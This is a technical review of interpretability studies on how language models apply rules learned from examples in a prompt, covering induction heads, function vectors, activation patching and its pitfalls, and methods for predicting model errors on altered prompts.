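In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) used path patching to study how models learn a new rule from a prompt. In off-by-one addition, the prompt gives examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and then asks for "3+3=". A model that follows the examples answers 7, and one that follows ordinary arithmetic answers 6. The task applies a new rule to ordinary tokens, and Ye and colleagues consider it probably absent from pretraining data, or at least very rare.

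They tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Phi-4. Each prompt contained up to 32 examples, and the correct answer never appeared among them, so the models could not find it by copying an earlier answer. All six models could do the task to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples.

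A model can succeed on an untrained rule without inferring it. Ye and colleagues also trained small transformers on an equal mix of ordinary addition and off-by-two addition. These models scored 75.7% on off-by-one addition, which was not in their training data, but only 16.0% and 10.6% on the two tasks that were. They seem to have averaged the two answers instead of using the examples to identify the task.

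Ye and colleagues compared an off-by-one prompt with one that has the same sums but ordinary answers. They put activations from the ordinary run into the off-by-one run and measured how far this moved the model from the off-by-one answer, 7, back toward the ordinary answer, 6. In Gemma-2 9B, they found 18 heads in three groups.

| Group | Heads | Where they attend | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
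| Previous-token heads | 8 | From an example's answer to the "=" before it | Record how the answer differs from the expected sum |
| Function induction heads | 6 | From the final "=" to the answers in the examples | Retrieve this difference and write "+1" |
| Consolidation heads | 4 | To the current token and the start of the text | Combine the candidate answers |

On this account, the model has computed 1+1 as 2 by the time it reaches the equals sign. The next token is 3, and the previous-token heads record the mismatch at that position. At the final equals sign, the function induction heads collect these records and change 6 to 7. The model's intermediate predictions for the two kinds of prompt begin to differ clearly only after layer 25 of 42. This fits the account, since it suggests that ordinary addition comes first.

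### From copying a token to inferring a function

An induction head retrieves a token B and predicts B regardless of what else the context suggests, which Ye and colleagues describe as inducing a constant function. The heads in Gemma-2 instead induce $f(x)=x+1$, where $x$ is a sum the model has just computed and which may not have appeared earlier in the prompt. In both cases, a previous-token head writes information at one position and a later head retrieves it.

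The two circuits are less alike in how their heads connect. In ordinary induction, the previous-token head's output feeds into the induction head's keys, which help determine where that head attends. Ye and colleagues found their previous-token heads by patching into the values of the function induction heads, which determine what those heads copy. Their experiment may be unable to show how the function induction heads find the earlier answers, because patching can't detect this if the heads attend to the same positions in ordinary addition.

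One function induction head does not fit the proposed sequence. It is in layer 25, while the earliest of the eight previous-token heads is in layer 29, so it must get its information from somewhere else.

Three further experiments test the account. In the first, Ye and colleagues used prompts with 16 examples and replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with those from a run on ordinary addition. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. Setting the function induction heads' outputs to zero or to their mean gave the same result as replacing them, so the effect does not depend on inserting information about ordinary addition.

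This is stronger evidence about generalization than most results from removing heads. Smaller margins on unfamiliar prompts could explain the losses that Song and colleagues found. But Gemma-2 loses the new rule and keeps the old one, whereas general damage should produce various wrong answers.

The second experiment moved the heads' outputs into a different prompt, "2=2" followed by "3=", where the model would normally answer 3. Ye and colleagues added the outputs of nine heads, the original six and three with weaker effects. One head raised the score of $x+1$, another lowered the score of $x$, and a third raised the scores of all digits above $x$. Only the sum of the heads' outputs looked like adding one. This shows that the outputs carry the new rule, or pieces of it, and not just the answer to one question. However, the results are changes in scores, so we can't tell from them how often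 the model's answer became 4.

The third experiment kept the 18 heads and knocked out the others. The average score of the ordinary answer minus that of the off-by-one answer was 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on off-by-one prompts. With only the circuit working, it was 0.56, so the circuit recovers

$$\frac{7.17-0.56}{7.17-(-1.26)}=78.4\%$$

of the gap. That sounds like most of the behavior, but 0.56 is positive, so the circuit on its own still favors the ordinary answer on average. It would have to recover at least 85% of the gap to favor the right one. Adding six more heads raised the figure to 89%, but two of them fit none of the three groups.

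The account has other gaps. Together, the consolidation heads work against the "+1", and Ye and colleagues say they do not understand why. Patching whole layers showed that MLPs also matter at some positions, but the analysis leaves them out. The search for heads used prompts with only four examples, on which Gemma-2 was right 33% of the time. Gemma-2 and Mistral also did better when the correct answer had appeared in an earlier example, which Ye and colleagues take as a tentative sign that these two models rely more on copying than on function induction.

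They found the same three groups in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, although Mistral's consolidation heads were weaker. In Llama-2, which got only 6% of single-digit questions right, the heads' combined effect was closer to adding two.

### The same heads in other tasks

Ye and colleagues then tested whether Gemma-2 uses the same six heads for other tasks in which an unexpected shift follows a familiar step. The tasks were off-by-two addition, multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted forward by one letter, a Caesar cipher that turns "c" into "e", and addition in base eight.

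Replacing the six heads' outputs lowered accuracy substantially on all four tasks. Accuracy fell to 12% on the shifted questions and 36% on the cipher, and replacing the three weaker heads' outputs as well brought both to about zero. The heads therefore matter well beyond the task used to find them. But all four tasks involve some kind of shift, and Ye and colleagues do not claim that the mechanism can handle every function.

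Base-eight addition shows how a mechanism can produce correct answers without following the right rule. An earlier study suggested that models add base-eight numbers as if they were ordinary numbers and then add 22 to the result. Ye and colleagues propose that Gemma-2 adds in base ten and then adjusts the digits. They divided the questions by which digits need adjusting and tested 100 of each kind.

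| Digits that need adjusting | Example | Base-ten answer | Right digits adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | 93% |
| Both | 13 + 35 = 50 | 48 | 16% |
| Last only | 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | 14% |

The model does well mainly where base eight and base ten give the same answer. When the heads' outputs were replaced, it made no adjustments on any of the 300 questions, so the heads account for both the correct adjustments and the unnecessary ones. They seem to apply a shift without reliably detecting whether the question needs one.

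### Evidence within a prompt and between prompts

Moving a head's output into a different kind of prompt is a demanding test that many heads that look important may fail. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of evidence about what a head does.

| Evidence | Test |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Does disabling the head damage one type of question more than others? |
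| Decodability | Can a simple classifier identify the task from the head's output? |
| Repair within a prompt | After disabling the head, does restoring its own output undo the damage? |
| Transfer between prompts | Does moving its output to another prompt make the model perform the first prompt's computation? |

Quirke studied versions of Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. Passing the first three tests did not imply passing the fourth.

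The clearest example is a head in the first layer of Qwen2.5 that matters for questions such as what time it is some hours before or after a given time. Disabling a set of five heads that includes it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 nats for other types of question. When Quirke disabled this head alone, restoring its activations over the second half of the prompt reversed 82% of the effect, while restoring them as the model produced its answer reversed only 6%. One plausible interpretation is that the head carries information about whether to add or subtract.

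Quirke then moved the head's state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. In a control, the state came from a prompt with the same computation as the target, and the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338, making it about 3.8 times as likely. The change of operation therefore can't explain the first increase, which would look like successful transfer without the control. The log-probabilities of implausible answers also rose, so the head seems to carry a broad mixture of information about its prompt.

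A head's layer also limits what it could carry. A first-layer head reads only the original token vectors, so it could pass on the word "after" but not an operation that earlier layers would have to work out first.

In the examples Quirke describes in detail, eight heads or sets of heads could repair damage from the prompt side, but none showed clean transfer. Three moved the answers no more specifically than their controls did, and the other five had almost no effect or a negative one. One Llama-3 head repaired all the damage within its own prompt, but moving its state to another prompt changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001.

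Decodability was especially weak evidence, because the type of question could be decoded from random heads in the same layers at least as well as from the selected heads.

Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. These cover all three models and all five types, but each type had only 25 questions, and most of the transfer results lack confidence intervals. The way Quirke chose heads may also have made transfer more likely to fail. Quirke chose heads that matter for clock times as a whole, and such heads need not distinguish addition from subtraction. Ye and colleagues searched for heads whose outputs differ between two rules, so it is less surprising that those outputs carried a rule into another prompt.

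A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a successful one. In one check, Quirke inserted a known function vector, an internal representation of a task, into a Qwen2.5 prompt that did not specify the task. The success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task.

In another check, Quirke trained small transformers to add and subtract, using three random seeds. One formed a compact internal signal for the operation, and changing that signal raised the rate of switching to the other operation from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random control. The other two formed no strong signal of this kind, so they could not serve as checks. The method can work in principle, but neither check shows that it would detect an operation carried by attention heads in a large model when the prompt specifies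 a different one, so Quirke does not claim that large models lack such a state.

The copying explanation can be true without this kind of transfer. An induction head's output carries the token it has retrieved, and the rule "copy what followed last time" lies in the weights that determine where the head attends. Moving the output to another prompt should therefore raise the score of that token, such as "Matthew", without making the model copy anything else. Patching the keys or the attention pattern would test the rule better.

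### Patching a subspace through a dormant pathway

A head's output may mix several kinds of information, so researchers also patch single directions or small subspaces. If $v$ is a direction of length one, patching it from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$x_B^{\text{patched}}=x_B+\left(v^{\top}x_A-v^{\top}x_B\right)v$$

and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can produce exactly the expected answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

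Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units with values $(x,0,x)$, and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. In normal operation, only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes

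$$0\times3+2\times2+1\times1=5$$

as if we had patched the third unit. The first unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the patch moved this difference into the second, where it could affect the output. The result would suggest that the first two units carry the number, although the network never uses them to do so.

Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 on IOI. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to choose the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these groups but seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in this MLP so that patching it would reverse the signal, and trained another in the residual stream for comparison. In the table, a reduction above 100% means the model favors the wrong name on average.

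| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

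Patching one direction in the MLP activation removes nearly half of the logit difference, but patching the entire activation, which includes that direction, slightly helps the model. Most of the direction's effect also disappears without the part that the MLP's output matrix discards. This matrix reduces 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the output, which makes it easy to find a direction that misleadingly looks important. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream, however, passes the same checks.

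Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition is too broad because it can also count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they agree the examples have been useful to the field. The small network supports part of their objection. As Makelov and colleagues note, rotating its hidden units makes the misleading direction the one that carries the number, so which direction counts as misleading depends on how one describes the network. Geiger also co-authored the later conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

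The dispute is partly about what to call an illusion. The result with random weights is hard to reconcile with the idea that a successful patch reveals something the MLP has learned. Whichever side is right, a researcher who finds an effective direction should at least patch the whole component and remove the part of the direction that cannot affect later computation.

Song and colleagues' bridge subspace is less exposed to this problem because it lies in the residual stream, which carries everything that reaches later layers at a given position. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found no direction after layer 8 that every later component ignores. But Song and colleagues deleted or isolated their subspace without exchanging its contents between prompts. Their account predicts that replacing only the subspace's information about the previous token would make an induction head attend to a different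 position. A patch could test this prediction and whether the effect is equal for names and symbols.

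## Checking other mechanisms that could produce the same success

A model may depend on a head for reasons other than induction. On a symbolized prompt, a head classified as an induction head could instead carry a description of the task or the meaning of a word. Other heads, or components other than attention heads, could also implement a rule that works on new tokens. Evidence for induction in particular has to come from experiments in which these alternatives predict a different result than induction does.

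### Function vectors

Some heads seem to infer the task from the examples in a prompt and pass on a compact representation of it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, call this representation a function vector. For a task such as giving antonyms, they extract it in four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples, and average each head's output at the last token.
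2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. Run the model on these prompts with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and select the heads that produce the largest average rise.
4. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for the task.

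The function vector for task $t$ is therefore

$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on that task. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, they selected 10 of the 448 heads. They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model, in prompts that did not show the task.

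| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These are averages over six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and past tenses. They include only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

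Induction cannot explain the results on prompts without examples, because those prompts contain no earlier answer to copy. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued "The word X means", where X is a test word, it produced the antonym of X 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

A function vector could work simply by favoring a set of likely answers, such as the names of capitals. To test this, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favor the same top 100 tokens in the same proportions. On antonyms, accuracy was 48.2% with the original vector and 4.8% with the substitute. On capitals, it was 83.2% with the original and 58.1% with the substitute, so favoring likely answers explains much more of the effect on capitals than on antonyms.

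Some function vectors can also be combined. Adding the vectors for "give the capital of the first country in a list" and "copy the last item", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item", should produce a vector for "give the capital of the last country". GPT-J gave the correct capital 60% of the time with the combined vector and 32% of the time with ten examples of the task. When the task was to translate the last word into French, the combined vector did much worse than the examples, at 6% against 45%. Adding task representations can therefore sometimes let a model perform a new combination of known steps without copying earlier answers.

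However, a function vector seems to activate abilities the model already has. Adding it in late layers has little effect, which suggests that later layers have to carry out the task. In the symbolized category test, the correct answer after "lettuce is" depends on a symbol chosen for that prompt alone. A vector averaged over prompts with different symbols might encode "give the label of the most similar item", but it could not encode the label itself, so something else would have to retrieve it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) instead takes the vector from a single prompt. Such a vector could contain a copied label as well as the task, so it is less useful for distinguishing the two accounts.

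### Removing one kind of head and keeping the other

Function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Induction heads might attend there too, so the two kinds are easy to confuse in an experiment. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored heads for induction by their attention on repeated random tokens and for function vectors by Todd and colleagues' replacement test, then took the top 2% of heads on each score.

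In seven models, no head was in both lists, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But in most models, the heads in each list also ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other list's score. Removing enough heads of one kind will therefore also remove some that contribute to the other mechanism.

To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed each type while sparing the top 2% of the other. They removed a head by replacing its output with its mean output, then tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to choose the heads, with ten examples per prompt.

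In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy greatly, even when the top induction heads stayed in place. The two kinds of heads mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the difference between them grew with model size. On the other measure of in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts later tokens in a text than earlier ones, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank in larger models.

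This contradicts the claim that induction heads produce most learning from examples in large models. It also offers another explanation for the performance losses that Crosbie and Shutova found, since they did not spare function-vector heads. But when a head performs both the induction and function-vector roles, removing or sparing it affects both, so the experiment cannot show which one performance depended on.

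The way the heads were chosen also favors function-vector heads. These were chosen for raising the probability of correct answers on tasks with examples, and the removal test uses other tasks of the same general kind. Induction heads were chosen only by where they attend on random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but does not eliminate it.

The tasks also limit the conclusion. Most are taken or adapted from Todd and colleagues' collection, where many tasks, such as capitals and antonyms, call for a word that the prompt need not contain, so copying helps little. Song and colleagues found large losses on symbolized prompts, where the answer is an arbitrary string that the model can only get from the prompt. Both findings can be true, but Song and colleagues did not spare function-vector heads either, so their losses may come partly from those heads.

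Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads during the training of seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, and these fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

Induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, or function-vector heads may always do a mixture of jobs, with their induction scores falling as they add more. Yin and Steinhardt consider the mixture less likely because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. They suggest testing the stepping-stone idea by removing induction heads during training. Accuracy on the tasks also began to rise at about the time induction heads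 appeared, long before function-vector heads were strong, so induction may explain some of a model's early success even if it explains little at the end of training.

### Copying words by their meaning

Token induction copies one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads, which they call concept induction heads, that copy whole words by meaning. They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

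To find these heads, they used words that a tokenizer splits into several pieces, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained a random sequence followed by the word, then the same sequence followed by "w". They patched each head's output from the position just before the second "w" into a prompt without the earlier repetition and measured the probability of "ax". A head that retrieved only the next token, "w", should not raise the probability of "ax", so a rise suggests that the head retrieved more of the word. When they used random tokens instead of real words, the largest effects were at least three times smaller.

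The two kinds of head also attend to different places. Token induction heads attend to the token they are about to copy, while concept induction heads tend to attend to the end of the word, where models often store its meaning. Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of each kind with their means while the models copied or transformed lists of ten words. In Llama-2-7B, the results were as follows:

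| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | No effect | Fails |
| Copying English words | No effect | No effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |

General damage to the model cannot easily explain this pattern, because removing each set of heads impairs tasks that the model can still do without the other set. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token induction heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token induction heads from Llama-2-7B and asked it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead.

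These findings narrow the role of token induction, but they also fit Song and colleagues' strongest result. Models can copy names and English words by either route, while strings such as `&^` have little meaning to copy and so probably depend on the token route. This would explain why removing induction heads damaged symbolized IOI and spared ordinary IOI, without assuming that the model had memorized anything about Anna or Matthew. If so, removing both kinds of head together should also damage ordinary IOI.

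Patching experiments show that concept induction heads mainly carry which word to express, while function-vector heads mainly carry what to do with it, even though in each of the two Llama models a single head scores highest as both kinds. In Llama-2-7B, Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word, and the model output the Chinese word for "child". When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

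### Induction over abstract roles

A model can also learn a pattern from examples that share no tokens. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of random tokens, followed by the first two tokens of a third. The model completed the pattern correctly 95% of the time. Copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token cannot solve this task, because the tokens in the third example are new.

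In one proposed mechanism, three types of attention heads work in sequence. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers mark each token with its role, A or B. Symbolic induction heads in middle layers then predict the next role, and retrieval heads in later layers find the token with that role in the current example.

To show that a head carries a role and not a token, they patched between prompts with the same correct answer. In simplified form, with one complete example each:

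| Prompt | Example | Incomplete example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, ABA | cat dog cat | sun map | sun |
| Source, ABB | dog cat cat | map sun | sun |

If a head carries the token "sun", patching it from the source into the target changes nothing. If it carries the role B, the model should choose the second token of the target's incomplete example, "map", which is wrong for both prompts. Yang and colleagues found heads with this effect in the early and middle layers. Removing heads of any of the three types soon brought the probability of the correct answer close to zero. Their control heads came from the same layers but had the lowest patching scores there, so this comparison is less demanding than one with random heads.

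Symbolic induction scores correlated at 0.82 with function-vector scores, but at only 0.13 with ordinary induction scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. If so, the two accounts describe one mechanism, in which induction over roles produces the task representation. But most heads score near zero on both measures, so a few high-scoring heads can dominate the correlation. For this reason, Yin and Steinhardt avoid relying on correlations across all heads.

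These results contradict the idea that literal token matching explains success on any abstract pattern. They support a broader version of the induction account, in which later heads combine information from earlier heads and then copy a token from the prompt.

Yang and colleagues also found that the first two types of head produced similar outputs whenever the role was the same, although the outputs kept some information about the tokens. Without the patching, this similarity would be weak evidence. According to Quirke, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that the heads that cause a behavior are largely different from the heads that encode invariant information. A head whose output stays the same when symbols replace names, or when the prompt's format changes, may therefore contribute little to the model's success on both versions.

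Function vectors vary in how well they work when the prompt format changes. Across 20 other prompt templates without examples, Todd and colleagues' vectors gave GPT-J an average accuracy of 40.0%, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends their extraction method from examples to other kinds of task prompt, so researchers can compare the attention heads selected for each format.

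### The same rule in a network without attention

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. Their transformers formed symbol abstraction heads, but not the symbolic induction and retrieval heads that Yang and colleagues describe. Instead, the later layers gradually rotated the residual stream at the last position until the correct token was in the part that determines the output. So two models can share a behavior and part of a circuit but use different mechanisms to complete the task.

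Another experiment tested whether a model had learned the pattern or only which tokens tend to fill each role. In the most biased training data, half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B. The test reversed these roles. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models trained on this data did well in distribution but failed the reversed test. Models with larger vocabularies passed it at every level of bias.

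As an internal measure, Li and Webb shifted the activation at the third token from its average under one rule to its average under the other, and counted how often the answer changed to match. This flip rate fell from 98% with unbiased data to almost zero with fully biased data, while accuracy on familiar data stayed near its maximum. But models trained on unbiased data with 100 tokens had a flip rate of only 5% and still generalized to new sequences from the same distribution, so they probably used another solution that also works on those sequences.

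Multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads, also showed a high flip rate, and they responded to vocabulary size and bias much as the transformers did. So a network can, in principle, apply an abstract rule to new combinations of tokens without attention heads. But these sequences are short and have a fixed layout, so the network can learn to compare particular positions directly. Finding a repeated token anywhere in a long text is a different problem, and the result does not show that pretrained language models solve it without attention.

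### Rerouting tokens without representing the function

A model may also apply a function without representing which function it is. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a small transformer with two encoder layers and two decoder layers. Each prompt defines some symbols and shows what a function does to them. For example:

- The symbols A, B and D mean red, blue and pink.
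- "B S D" gives "pink blue pink".
- The question is what "A S B" gives.

The function S outputs its last argument, then its first, then its last again, so the answer is "blue red blue". The test prompts contained combinations of symbols and functions that were not in training, and the model got 94% of them right.

The circuit first converts the example's output into positions, here third, first, third. It then links the new arguments to those positions, with red at the first and blue at the third. Finally, it retrieves the colors in the order the example specifies. Tang and colleagues tested this by swapping the two arguments' position information. The head that selects the output shifted its attention to the other color, and the model's accuracy fell to 76%. Random changes to the positions did not produce the same systematic shift. The model still gave many correct answers because other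 heads perform part of the same function.

Simple classifiers did no better than chance at identifying the function from the model's activations. This argues against a function vector in this model, although simple classifiers could miss information encoded in a more complicated form. The mechanism is closer to induction, because it retrieves tokens from the prompt and works for any arguments, but unlike ordinary induction it matches positions rather than tokens.

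Because this circuit depends on position, accuracy fell to chance when Tang and colleagues moved the function symbol from the second position to the first, changing "A S B" to "S A B". A mechanism can therefore apply to new symbols in new combinations and still fail after a small change in layout. A positional circuit could also solve symbolized IOI if the prompts always name the recipient second.

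Arithmetic may not require a general procedure either. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with many narrow heuristics. As a simplified example, for a sum such as 38 + 27, one heuristic might favor answers between 60 and 70, and another might favor answers that end in 5. Together they pick out 65, although neither computes the sum. Enough such heuristics would correctly answer many sums that were never in the training data.

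This matters for GSM8K-rand, which changes both the names and the numbers in word problems. A model could copy the unfamiliar names by induction and calculate with heuristics that work on familiar ranges of numbers. Testing new names with the original numbers, and new numbers with the original names, would separate the effects of copying and arithmetic. If heuristics do the arithmetic, errors should cluster on sums that few heuristics cover, whatever names the problem uses.

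### Separating copied symbols from task information

The category task can be used to distinguish token induction from the main alternative explanations. Suppose the target prompt labels sports `@%`, plants `!&` and animals `#@`, and ends with "lettuce is". An experimenter could patch a set of heads at the last token from either of two source prompts, one with the same query but with the symbols for plants and animals swapped, and one with the same symbols but ending with "horse is". The correct answer to both source prompts is `#@`, but the explanations predict different results when the heads are patched into the target.

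| What the heads carry | Source with exchanged symbols | Source with "horse is" |
|---|---|---|
| The copied symbol | Answer changes to `#@` | Answer changes to `#@` |
| The category of the item | Answer stays `!&` | Answer changes to `#@` |
| Only the general task | Answer stays `!&` | Answer stays `!&` |

Each symbol should be a single token, and all three prompts should give the examples in the same order. An unchanged answer could also mean that the heads have no effect here, so this test needs a removal experiment too. That experiment could repeat Yin and Steinhardt's design on ordinary and symbolized prompts, leaving in place the heads that are on both lists. If token induction explains the success with new symbols, removing the remaining induction heads should reduce the correct answer's margin over the alternatives more on symbolized prompts than on ordinary ones. It should also reduce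 that margin more than removing other heads from the same layers does.

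## Using an explanation to predict behavior on new data

Researchers who know how a model solves a task should be able to predict where it will succeed and fail. Most of the experiments so far test an explanation by changing the model, for example by removing heads or exchanging activations. Predicting what an unchanged model does with new input tests a claim about generalization more directly.

Two studies try to predict a model's behavior on new data from how it processes familiar data. Huang and colleagues locate variables that a pretrained model uses on familiar prompts, then use them to predict which of its answers to altered prompts are wrong. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) train hundreds of small transformers and use their attention patterns on familiar data to predict which rule each one follows on unfamiliar data. The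 two groups reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether such predictions need causal evidence.

### Locating a causal variable

Huang and colleagues start from a causal model, a short description of the steps that solve a task. For IOI, the steps are to read the three names, work out whether the answer is the first or the second name, and output the name at that position. The position variable is the intermediate result, "first" or "second". They then look for a part of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that encodes this variable.

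An interchange intervention tests a candidate by activation patching:

1. Take a base prompt, such as "Mary and John were working at the shop. John decided to give a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the first name.
2. Take a source prompt whose answer is in the other position, such as "Anna and Matthew were working at the station. Anna decided to give a basketball to". The answer is "Matthew", the second name.
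3. Patch the candidate's contents from the source run into the base run, and let the model complete the base prompt.

If the candidate carries the position, the model should now answer "John", the second name in the base prompt. If it carries the name itself, the answer should be "Matthew", and if it carries nothing relevant, the answer should stay "Mary".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for good candidates among subspaces of the residual stream, each described by a matrix $Q$ with orthonormal rows. As with a single direction, the exchange takes the part inside the subspace from the source run and keeps the rest from the base run. DAS adjusts $Q$ by gradient descent to make the answer the causal model predicts, here "John", as likely as possible over many pairs of prompts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the language model gives the predicted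 answer.

For IOI, Huang and colleagues trained $Q$ on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly. The best subspace had 256 dimensions and lay in layers 9 to 12, at the second occurrence of the repeated name. They searched only the residual stream, which reduces the risk of misleading directions like those Makelov and colleagues found. Predicting errors is a separate check, since there is no obvious reason why a subspace that works only through a dormant pathway would predict when the model will be wrong.

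### Predicting errors on altered prompts

In counterfactual simulation, the new prompt, say one with the names of two Chinese poets, serves as the source. The experimenter moves the contents of its position subspace into $k$ familiar base prompts and computes

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\left[\text{answer to base prompt } i \text{ after the exchange}=\text{predicted answer}\right]$$

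If the second poet is the right answer, the model should now complete each base prompt with that prompt's own second name. A score near 1 suggests that the model has computed the position as it does on familiar prompts, so its answer is probably right. A low score suggests that it has not. Averaging over many base prompts reduces the influence of anything else they contain.

The predicted answer depends on whether the position should be "first" or "second". Huang and colleagues let this value come from either the new prompt or the model's own answer. Deriving it from the prompt requires solving the task, and anyone who can do that could check the model's answer directly. Taking it from the model's answer is more useful in practice, because it tests whether that answer agrees with the internal variable when nobody knows the correct answer.

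The method also needs the model's activations on the new prompt, so it can flag an answer as unreliable only after the model has processed the prompt. We can't use it to predict which kinds of prompts will lead to unreliable answers.

The measure of success is the AUC-ROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. The AUC-ROC measures only ranking, so a method with a high value may still be unable to predict how far accuracy will fall.

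Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with three other methods. A confidence score uses the probability the model gives to its own output. Correctness probing trains a linear classifier on activations from right and wrong answers. Value probing trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", and treats an uncertain reading as a sign of error.

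They tested the methods on their five tasks and the ten prompt changes covered earlier. Counterfactual simulation had the best score on 8 of the 10 changes and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table shows six of the changes. For the confidence method, it reports the best of four versions in each row, which favors that method.

| Change to the prompt | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Classifier at the last token |
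|---|---|---|---|
| IOI with names of Chinese poets | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Lira sign for dollar sign | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| City task, field names in another language | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
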